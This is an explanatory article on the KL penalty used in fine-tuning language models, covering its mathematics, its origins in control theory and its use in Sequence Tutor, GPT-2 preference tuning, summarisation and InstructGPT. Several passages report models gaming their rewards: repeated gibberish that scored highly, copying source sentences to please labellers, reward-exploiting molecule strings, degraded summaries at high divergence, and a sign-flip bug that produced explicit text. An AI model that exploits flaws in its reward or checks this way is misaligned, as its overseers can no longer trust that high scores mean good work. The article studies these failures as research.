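# The KL penalty in fine-tuning language models and its use in image and other generative models

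## Language models, reward models and the KL divergence

The KL penalty is a term that developers add to the training objective when they fine-tune a generative model to earn a higher reward. It reduces an output's reward according to how much more probable the output is under the model being trained than under a fixed model, usually a copy from before fine-tuning. This keeps the new model close to the old one. KL stands for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the underlying measure of difference between probability distributions in 1951. The penalty became widespread in the training of chat models after 2019, and researchers then applied it to generators of images, video, speech and molecules. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped it. People credit the penalty with several benefits, but it has been hard to confirm that it preserves what a model could do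 before fine-tuning, which is one of them.

### From text prediction to a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these. With x for the prompt and y for a reply of T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

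In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model already has this form. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action, so GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could serve as a policy without any changes. The policy, written π, is the model being trained.

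Developers train language models in several stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to a very large body of existing text. The pretrained model continues text well but answers questions badly. It may follow one question with three more, because its training text contains lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of prompts with good replies, often written by people. This produces the supervised baseline, or SFT model.

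Next comes the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the preferred reply, y_c, above that of the rejected one, y_r. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

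loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ of the score difference is the predicted probability that a person prefers y_c. If y_c scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference. The comparisons cover only the kinds of text that people saw, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores anything else.

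The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy generates replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the better ones. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better the outcome was than a second network had predicted at that point. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lowers the others, and then draws a fresh batch.

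### The KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over samples from P:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change the value, so the divergence isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, though engineers often call it one.

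Let π_ref be the reference model, the fixed model from which developers measure the policy's divergence. Reverse KL is KL(π || π_ref), an average over the policy's own outputs. Forward KL is KL(π_ref || π), an average over the reference model's outputs. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C, and that training could lead to either of two policies:

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
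|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow policy (almost never gives B) | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Straying policy (often gives C) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

For the narrow policy, the reverse KL is 0.98 ln(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.49) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01), which is 0.66 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.62. The forward KL, which uses the reference model's probabilities as weights, is 0.50 ln(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) + 0, which is −0.34 + 1.91 = 1.57. So forward KL is large when the policy abandons something the reference model often produces, while reverse KL is large when the policy produces something the reference model hardly ever would.

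If the narrow policy stops giving B and moves B's remaining 0.01 to A, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.68. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, concludes from the same arithmetic that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. This is slightly too strong, because although B's term is zero, its probability has moved to A and increased A's term. In general, when a policy collapses onto one output, the reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that output's reference probability. This is 0.69 nats for A and would be much larger for one exact paragraph of text.

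Reverse KL also does less to restore a kind of reply the rarer that reply becomes under the policy. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradients of both directions with respect to the scores that a model turns into probabilities. For forward KL, the gradient is the policy's probability minus the reference's. For reverse KL, it is the policy's probability times a centred log-ratio. For reply B under the narrow policy, the gradient's size is 0.48 with forward KL and 0.045 with reverse KL, so the pull to restore B is about ten times weaker with reverse KL.

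Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Pretraining is mode-covering because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, fitting a model to text minimises the forward KL from the data to the model, which forces the model to keep some probability on everything in the corpus. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning also minimises forward KL on its demonstrations, since its loss differs from the forward KL only by a constant. The standard penalty uses reverse KL to measure departures from this broad distribution. Developers can use forward KL instead, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two on a small model learning mathematics and got better results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task needed.

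The names "forward" and "reverse" are unreliable because they depend on which distribution an author regards as the fixed target. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), for example, call KL(π || π_ref) "forward" in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. The order of the arguments in the formula shows which divergence is meant.

### The penalised objective

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty means choosing π to maximise

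E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) )

where the prompts x come from the training set, the replies y come from the policy, and the KL term is likewise an average over those prompts. The KL coefficient, β, sets the price of divergence in reward points per nat. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and with β at zero only the reward counts. For any β above zero the objective has an exact optimum, a reweighted copy of the reference distribution.

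Nobody can sum over all possible replies to compute the KL term, and reverse KL makes this unnecessary. It is an average over the policy's own samples, which reinforcement learning generates anyway. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted the log-ratio of each sampled reply from its reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average of this over samples is the objective above. Although the average log-ratio cannot be negative, the log-ratio for a single reply can be, which slightly increases that reply's reward.

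Because the probability of a reply is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log-ratio:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

A three-token reply might have token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy, and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the reference model. The token log-ratios are then 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10. The whole reply has probability 0.36 under the policy and 0.12 under the reference model, and log(0.36/0.12) is also 1.10. An implementation can therefore run both models over the sampled text and apply a penalty of β times the log-ratio at each token. The reward model gives only one score for the whole reply, but the token penalties show which tokens caused the divergence.

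Because the KL divergence is summed over tokens, small shifts also accumulate with length. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues held a small model to a KL target of 8 nats over continuations of 24 tokens. That averages a third of a nat per token, which makes a typical token about 1.4 times as likely as under the reference model. Over the whole continuation, the policy's samples become about 3,000 times as likely, on geometric average.

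### PPO's step limit is a different thing

PPO has a restraint of its own, and it is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. Its purpose is to stop a single batch of data from moving the policy too far. PPO compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, π_old, and computes the ratio ρ = π / π_old for each token. The objective for a token with advantage A is

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

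with ε typically 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the batch was drawn, the objective rises until that probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond it. There is then nothing to gain from pushing further on this batch.

After each batch, however, π_old is reset to the current policy, and the clipping range is reset with it. A token's probability can therefore grow by 20% a round, from 0.0001 to over 0.9 after fifty rounds, without ever crossing the clipping boundary. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. The KL penalty is measured from π_ref, which stays fixed, so it grows as the policy moves away, however slowly. *OR Else* (2026) makes the same distinction, with the frozen reference as an anchor and the policy that generated the batch as the base for each local update.

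Some of the confusion goes back to the original PPO paper, which also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient named β. That penalty, KL(π_old || π), was measured from the previous policy and limited how far each update moved the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping, at best 0.74 with the penalty, and −0.39 with neither. Later writers have added to the confusion by using terms for step limits to describe the penalty to the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for example, calls that penalty a trust region.

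Neither device strictly limits how far the policy can move. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that clipping can still leave the new policy too far from the old one, and its code stops updating early when the KL between the two passes a threshold. In language-model training, the clip may have no effect at all. Lambert points out that developers often take only one gradient step per batch. The policy and π_old are then identical when the step is computed, so every ratio is 1 and only the KL penalty restrains the policy. Practice varies, though. The smaller models in the open Tülu 3 family were trained with four update passes per batch, and the largest with one.

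He and colleagues argue that the two restraints interfere with each other, because each update must keep the policy close to both the starting model and the current policy, which drift apart during training. They replaced part of the penalty for diverging from the starting model with a penalty for diverging from the current policy, which is equivalent to using a reference model that changes during training. On a helpfulness task, a language model acting as judge preferred their version with clipping over the starting model in 90% of comparisons, against 81% for standard PPO. These preference rates don't show whether weakening the penalty to the starting model made the model worse in other respects.

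### What the penalty is supposed to do

Developers have given different reasons for including the penalty, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Ziegler and colleagues included it partly to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, such as how positive it sounded.

They also wanted the policy to stay in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the policy is still maximising a faulty score, only over a smaller set of policies. On this view the penalty is a last-resort hedge that limits the damage without correcting the reward model. The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much damage a given β prevents, which only experiments can determine.

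Diversity is another hope. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π || π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are, so the penalty contains a bonus for variety. The paper also proves that the best policy gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce. It concludes that collapse is impossible, but that probability may be one in a billion, too small for any user to notice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful account, in which maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards a single outcome. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, and the result depends on careful tuning of β.

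The KL penalty may not reliably preserve a model's prior knowledge, although He and colleagues name this as one of its two purposes. A policy identical to the reference model would have lost nothing, but the penalty is averaged only over the prompts in the reinforcement learning set. If none of those prompts asks for a translation, a model fine-tuned on chat requests can get worse at translation without increasing the penalty. Any protection is indirect, through the weights that all prompts share. In an early test, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3, a stronger penalty did not restore the benchmark performance lost in training.

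## From control theory to the first penalised language models, 2007–2019

The KL penalty used on language models comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a robot arm while minimising a cost function. A branch called KL control penalises the controller for every departure from the prior, a given probability distribution over the system's movements. The prior has the same place in the formula as π_ref does today, but for about ten years researchers did not use it to represent anything they wanted to preserve.

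### The prior as passive behaviour

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) considers a system that moves at random between a finite number of states when left alone. A controller can rescale the probability of each possible move. Its cost at each step is the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities, plus a cost for being in the current state.

Todorov describes the KL term as a penalty on each move. Suppose that a system goes left or right with equal probability, and a controller makes it go right 90% of the time. The penalty is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for each move right and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for each move left, which averages 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. Ziegler and colleagues later subtracted the same log-ratio from the reward of each sampled reply.

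The KL cost was attractive because it simplified the mathematics. Normally a controller has to search over actions in every state. With a KL cost, a formula gives the best probabilities, leaving a linear equation to solve. Todorov used this to compute shortest paths through a graph, with a random walk on the graph as the uncontrolled system. Here the KL cost was unwanted, because the length of a path does not depend on how likely a random walker is to follow it. Todorov therefore set the step cost so high that the KL cost hardly mattered. With a step cost of 50, the rounded results matched the exact path lengths.

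Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, used the prior to rule out physically impossible moves. If the prior gives a move zero probability, any controller that makes the move has an infinite KL cost. In their block-stacking task, the prior picked a stack at random and either moved one block a place to the left or right or left it where it was. The goal was to move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The best controller was equally likely to start left or right, because both routes are equally good. For continuous systems with Gaussian noise, they showed that the KL cost becomes a cost on the square of the control force, so it measures something like effort.

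Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, allowed the prior to be any policy. A uniform prior, which favours no action over another, gave back the ordinary control problem. They also proposed replacing the prior after each round with the policy just found, and proved that the expected cost then never rises between rounds. Updating the prior this way limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, much like PPO's clipping.

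### Sequence Tutor: a trained model becomes the prior

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017; first posted in 2016) used a trained generator as the prior. The generator was a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, trained to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. It reached 92% accuracy on held-out melodies, but its own compositions were dull, with frequent rests and the same note repeated many times.

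Rules from a textbook on composition could correct such faults: stay in key, resolve large leaps, repeat short motifs, don't repeat single notes too often. But nobody would claim that these rules define a good melody. Earlier researchers in translation and dialogue had started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model and let training overwrite it, which makes sense if the reward captures the whole task. Jaques and colleagues wanted the data to supply whatever their rules left out. They kept a frozen copy of the network and penalised the new policy for diverging from it, maximising

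E[ r(τ) ] / c − KL( q || p )

where τ is a whole melody, q is the policy's distribution over melodies and p is the frozen network's. Multiplying by c gives r − c KL, so c is the KL coefficient, β, under another name. They set it to 0.5 for melodies.

They used Q-learning to optimise this. For each possible next note, a network estimates the total reward still to come if the melody continues with that note and then proceeds as well as possible. Training moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the reward from the best continuation. Q-learning can reuse old melodies, whereas PPO needs fresh samples from the current policy.

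Jaques and colleagues compared three ways to include the frozen network. Plain Q-learning simply added log p to the reward for each note. That is only half of the KL penalty, because it lacks the −log π term that rewards variety, and the policy it learns always picks the single best note. The researchers brought randomness back by sampling in proportion to the exponentiated estimates. Ψ-learning, which they generalised from Rawlik and colleagues' algorithm, used the whole penalty and built the prior into the estimates. G-learning had the same objective but left the prior out of the estimates, and multiplied its probabilities back in when choosing a note. They generated 100,000 melodies from each model:

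| | Pretrained network | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

In 192 ratings of paired melodies, listeners significantly preferred all three new models to the pretrained network, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning.

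The paper's larger claim is that the policies kept what the network had learned from real songs. Its evidence is the average log-probability that the frozen network gave to each policy's notes. A control run with only the music rules as reward scored −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. All three penalised policies scored higher, but they had been trained to raise this score, so the result confirms that the penalty took effect and is little evidence of musical knowledge. The listening study compared the three policies with the pretrained network but left out the control run, so it can't show what the penalty contributed either. G-learning stayed closest to the frozen network by average log-probability, but listeners liked it least of the three.

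A second experiment applied Ψ-learning to molecules, written as strings in which C stands for carbon and N for nitrogen. With c at 2.85, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%. The molecules also became easier to synthesise, and their average score for solubility in oil rather than water, one of the reward's targets, rose from 2.07 to 4.21. A broader score for resemblance to known drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it too was part of the reward. The policy had drifted towards simple, carbon-rich molecules. Their strings are more likely to be valid, and the KL penalty hardly discourages carbon, which is already common under the pretrained network. Jaques and colleagues also found that a model could exploit the reward by writing a lone N or a long chain of Cs. A KL penalty discourages unusual outputs, so it does little to prevent shortcuts made of common symbols. Jaques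 and colleagues blocked these shortcuts by adding penalties to the reward itself.

### Learning dialogue from a fixed batch

Natasha Jaques then turned to chatbots with a largely different team. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019), they collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's response, using more than 40 dialogue models. They trained new policies on this batch alone, because conversations with people are expensive and they wanted to be able to test a policy before deploying it to users. The rewards came from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, long conversations and typed laughter, and from the chatbot asking questions.

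Q-learning tends to overestimate values when it learns from a fixed batch. Its target uses the highest of many estimates, which is often one that happens to be too high. These models chose among 20,000 words. If every word were really worth zero, and each estimate had an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one, the largest estimate would still be about 4. A policy that could explore would try the overrated word, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but training on a fixed batch doesn't allow this. The estimates are also least reliable for words that seldom occur in the batch, so the policy tends to choose replies about which it has no data.

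The KL penalty counteracts this by penalising replies that are improbable under the prior, a pretrained dialogue model. Replies that are probable under the prior are more likely to resemble those in the batch. This purpose is separate from keeping text fluent, and the penalty would be needed even if the reward function had no flaws.

Ninety paid workers chatted with the resulting bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, from fluency to empathy. The three bots without a KL penalty scored between 10.6 and 11.9 out of 35 in total, and the three with one scored between 14.0 and 14.7, a statistically significant improvement. One of the unpenalised bots had learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The worst bot used the prior only to propose candidate words, then chose the one with the highest estimate.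 Because nothing kept the estimates close to the prior, they had become unrealistic for ordinary language, and the bot chose odd words from the list.

Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that the penalised bots drew better reactions from users than the prior itself did, but that people did not rate their quality any higher. This is the most important comparison for judging the procedure. The penalty prevented the damage that reinforcement learning did to the other bots, but training on an incomplete set of rewards still did not produce better conversation.

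### GPT-2 and human preferences

Later in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI cited both papers when they applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained this policy with PPO on fresh samples, so its training no longer had the fixed-batch problem, though the reward model's training still did. In the simplest setup, people compared only texts from the original model, so the reward model's scores became less trustworthy as the policy moved away from the original.

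In two of the four tasks, the model wrote 24-token continuations of book excerpts, cheerful in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two, it wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens, of CNN and Daily Mail news articles in one and Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) in the other. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

The modified reward was r − β log(π/ρ), where ρ is the paper's symbol for the reference model, the language model before reinforcement learning. The second term was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, keep the reward model's scores valid, and act as an entropy bonus.

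Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, which they normalised so that the original model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. At β = 0.1, each nat of divergence therefore lowers the penalised reward by a tenth of a standard deviation. If a policy raises its average score by two standard deviations, the penalty cancels that gain at 20 nats, or at 67 nats if β is 0.03.

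Besides using the penalty, they guarded against a stale reward model on the summarisation tasks by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed and retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. With the same number of labels, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from the simpler setup about two thirds of the time. On the style tasks, collecting new comparisons during training made no difference.

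### The adaptive controller

On the style tasks Ziegler and colleagues set the divergence instead of β. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. They chose a target of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, and adjusted β during training to reach it:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

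new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 12. The relative error is (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2, so β is multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02, an increase of 2%. At 11 nats, β would grow by 1%. At 30 nats it would still grow by only 2%, because the clip limits the error to 0.2, and at 8 nats or below it would shrink by 2%. One noisy measurement therefore has little effect, but 35 consecutive increases of 2% would double β. A run of 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024 has nearly 2,000 batches, so β can still change greatly over a run.

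The controller pushes the KL divergence up when it is below the target. If the policy is earning a good reward at 5 nats and the target is 10, the controller keeps lowering β until the policy moves further from the reference model, whether or not this improves the text. A fixed β keeps the penalty per nat constant and lets the divergence vary, while the controller varies β to keep the divergence near the target.

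In *Lecture 10* of his course on these methods, Lambert traces the adaptive coefficient to the penalised version of PPO, which doubled or halved it to hold the KL divergence near a target. He notes that developers who still use the penalty have since gone back to a small, fixed coefficient β.

### What reward costs in divergence

Ziegler and colleagues tested how much reward a model could gain at a given KL divergence from the original, using a task where they knew the true reward. They replaced the labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and used its positivity score for each continuation as the reward for a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Because the penalised objective has a known optimum, they could estimate the highest possible reward at each KL value by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them.

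Reward rose with KL, and the samples became less natural. After 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, estimating the optimum became impractical. At 10 nats, an output typical of the policy may be about 22,000 times rarer under the original model, so finding enough such outputs would take an enormous number of samples.

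This curve shows the trade-off between reward and divergence when the reward is exactly what the experimenter asked for. It can't show when a learned reward model becomes a poor guide for the policy, because the test had no separate measure of quality.

### Training without the penalty

In the same paper, the policy trained without the penalty continued three different book excerpts with identical text, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave such outputs an average score of 8.0, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that they were positive.

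Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus. The outputs varied a little between samples but were still gibberish, with fragments like "Love this ride instantly tightly", and scored just as well. In this setting, the coherence must therefore have come from the rest of the KL penalty, which rewards text that is probable under the reference model. The Q-learning results in *Sequence Tutor* also support this, since listeners liked the version without the entropy term about as much as Ψ-learning, which had it.

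With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough for the style tasks. Labellers preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 88% of the time for cheerful text and 86% for descriptive text.

Summarisation went less well, because the policy learned to copy sentences from the source. OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the share of summary sentences that did not appear in the source fell from 91.7% before reinforcement learning to 2.5% after for news articles, and from 96.3% to 29.0% for Reddit posts. Labellers liked the copying, probably because copied sentences are quick to check, and even preferred the copies to summaries written by people, though the researchers disagreed. The penalty was active throughout but did not prevent the change. Copied sentences are fluent and relevant, so a term meant to protect fluency does little to discourage them.

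### The run with the signs flipped

Another failure came from a bug introduced while the researchers were reorganising their code. It flipped the sign of the reward on the sentiment task. This would normally have produced nonsense, but Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to write natural language with negative sentiment. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt it had to continue. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished.

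It isn't obvious why flipping both signs would leave the language intact. Reversing both terms in r − β log(π/ρ) gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy for leaving the reference model and should lead to gibberish. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script, offers a plausible reconstruction, while noting that OpenAI never published the exact details. The error would have occurred in two places, in the penalty and in the total that contains it. The penalty's own flip turns the total into r + β log(π/ρ), and flipping that total gives

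−r − β log(π/ρ)

The penalty has changed sign twice and is a cost again, but the reward has changed sign only once.

On this reading, the accident separated the effects of the reward and the penalty better than most planned experiments do. The reward determined what the policy wrote about, and the penalty kept the text readable whether its content was good or bad. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty was also intended to keep continuations on topic, but it failed to do so, since the policy turned every excerpt into pornography. This was a single run, however, and the paper gives neither its samples nor its KL values.

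### Which model served as the reference

In most of these runs, the reference model had not been trained on demonstrations of the task. For summarisation it was GPT-2 as pretrained on web pages, and for the style tasks it was GPT-2 after further training on books, with no selection for cheerful or descriptive passages. Ziegler and colleagues did lower the model's sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and used the adjusted model as the reference. At a temperature of 0.5, which they used for news, a token that had been four times as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. This made the penalty on unusual words heavier than it would have been with unmodified GPT-2 as the reference.

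The exception was a set of summarisation runs that began with supervised training on the datasets' own summaries and then applied reinforcement learning with the same number of human labels. These policies copied far less, with whole copied sentences making up 30% of their output on news and 6% on Reddit, compared with 98% and 71% for the policies that started from plain GPT-2. They were also less accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 20 accurate news summaries against 29 for the copying policy, and 11 accurate Reddit summaries against 26. Labellers preferred the copying policy in 74% of comparisons on news and 80% on Reddit. The starting model clearly affected the result, but the comparison can't show how much of this was due to the penalty, because in this method the policy's initial weights and the reference model are the same network.

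## The supervised baseline as reference: summarisation and InstructGPT, 2020–2022

In OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues began every policy with supervised training. They returned to Reddit posts, using models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters built like GPT-3, and first trained them on summaries written by the people who had posted. They used the resulting supervised baseline to write summaries for labellers to compare, and as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model. A frozen copy became the reference model for the KL penalty.

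### Why the reference had learned from people

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. First, it acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy exploring and stops it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Second, it keeps the policy's summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data. The second reason helps explain why they used the supervised baseline as the reference. Many of the training comparisons included the baseline's summaries, so the reward model's scores should be most reliable for similar text. Neither reason concerns preserving abilities other than summarising.

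They set β to 0.05, so a policy has to diverge by 20 nats before the penalty cancels one point of reward.

In Ziegler and colleagues' setup, PPO's reward-predicting network shared weights with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two because updates to the predictor could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. The separate networks also reached a higher reward.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The wholesale copying seen in 2019 did not recur. At 6.7 billion parameters, the overlap in word pairs between summary and post was 61% for the pretrained model, 49% for the supervised baseline and 46% for the final policy. Starting from a supervised model probably helped, but it isn't the only explanation, because Stiennon and colleagues had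 also trained their labellers much more closely. The policies also learned to write longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over its supervised baseline.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also tested the models on news articles, which were not used in the fine-tuning. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter policy 5.25, its supervised baseline 4.41 and the pretrained model 4.6. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.4. Reinforcement learning had not damaged the model's ability to summarise news, but that task is too similar to summarising Reddit posts for the result to show much about its effect on translation or arithmetic.

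### Lowering β until the summaries broke down

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust a reward model by training policies against an early version of it with a range of β values. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference, labellers at first liked the summaries more. Then their ratings dropped while the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising, until the two were negatively correlated.

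"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" includes samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the reference had reached 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, that is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token is roughly 180 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. One summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of different posts shared the same misspellings and ended with the same plea for help, though each still conveyed roughly what its post was about.

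A high KL divergence doesn't always mean worse text, however. Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from the supervised baseline and keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence of this procedure from the baseline has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 2,048, the largest value tried, best-of-N diverges from the supervised baseline by only 6.6 nats. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers found their summaries about equally good, although PPO had diverged further. The same limit in nats therefore allows different amounts of improvement depending on the method.

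### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure from summaries to almost any request a customer might type. They fine-tuned GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

In the first stage, contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned two GPT-3 models on these demonstrations. The SFT model, which they used in comparisons, went through the demonstrations 16 times. The model from which PPO started went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, because this had helped PPO. The researchers labelled the reference model "SFT" in the published formula, but according to the appendix on training, they used the PPO starting point for the KL penalty.

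For the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts, with nine replies giving 36 pairs to compare. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they grouped the pairs from each prompt into one training example. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size and shifted its scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

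The third stage was PPO on 31,000 prompts from customers. The policy generated 256,000 replies in 500 batches of 512, and the researchers trained on each batch once. They subtracted the KL penalty at each token and said this was to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

The first policies got worse at several standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term for ordinary language modelling. The full objective, to be maximised, is

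E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's reply and z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The last term rewards the policy for giving that text a high probability, just as pretraining did. The paper calls the model "PPO" when γ is zero and "PPO-ptx" when γ is 27.8, and it uses the name InstructGPT for the PPO-ptx version.

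The InstructGPT paper sets β to 0.02, so 50 nats of divergence reduces the reward by one point. A 200-token reply reaches 50 nats at an average divergence of 0.25 nats per token. This lenient penalty leaves the policy plenty of room to change its style.

Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time, because the researchers trained the policy on eight pretraining examples for every reply it wrote. With only four, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. Thirty-two gave better human ratings in early experiments but multiplied the training time. Even so, training the largest PPO-ptx model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

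### The alignment tax

People call the performance that a model loses on other tasks, when developers train it to follow human preferences, an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that are less well aligned. Their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt, include:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
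|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

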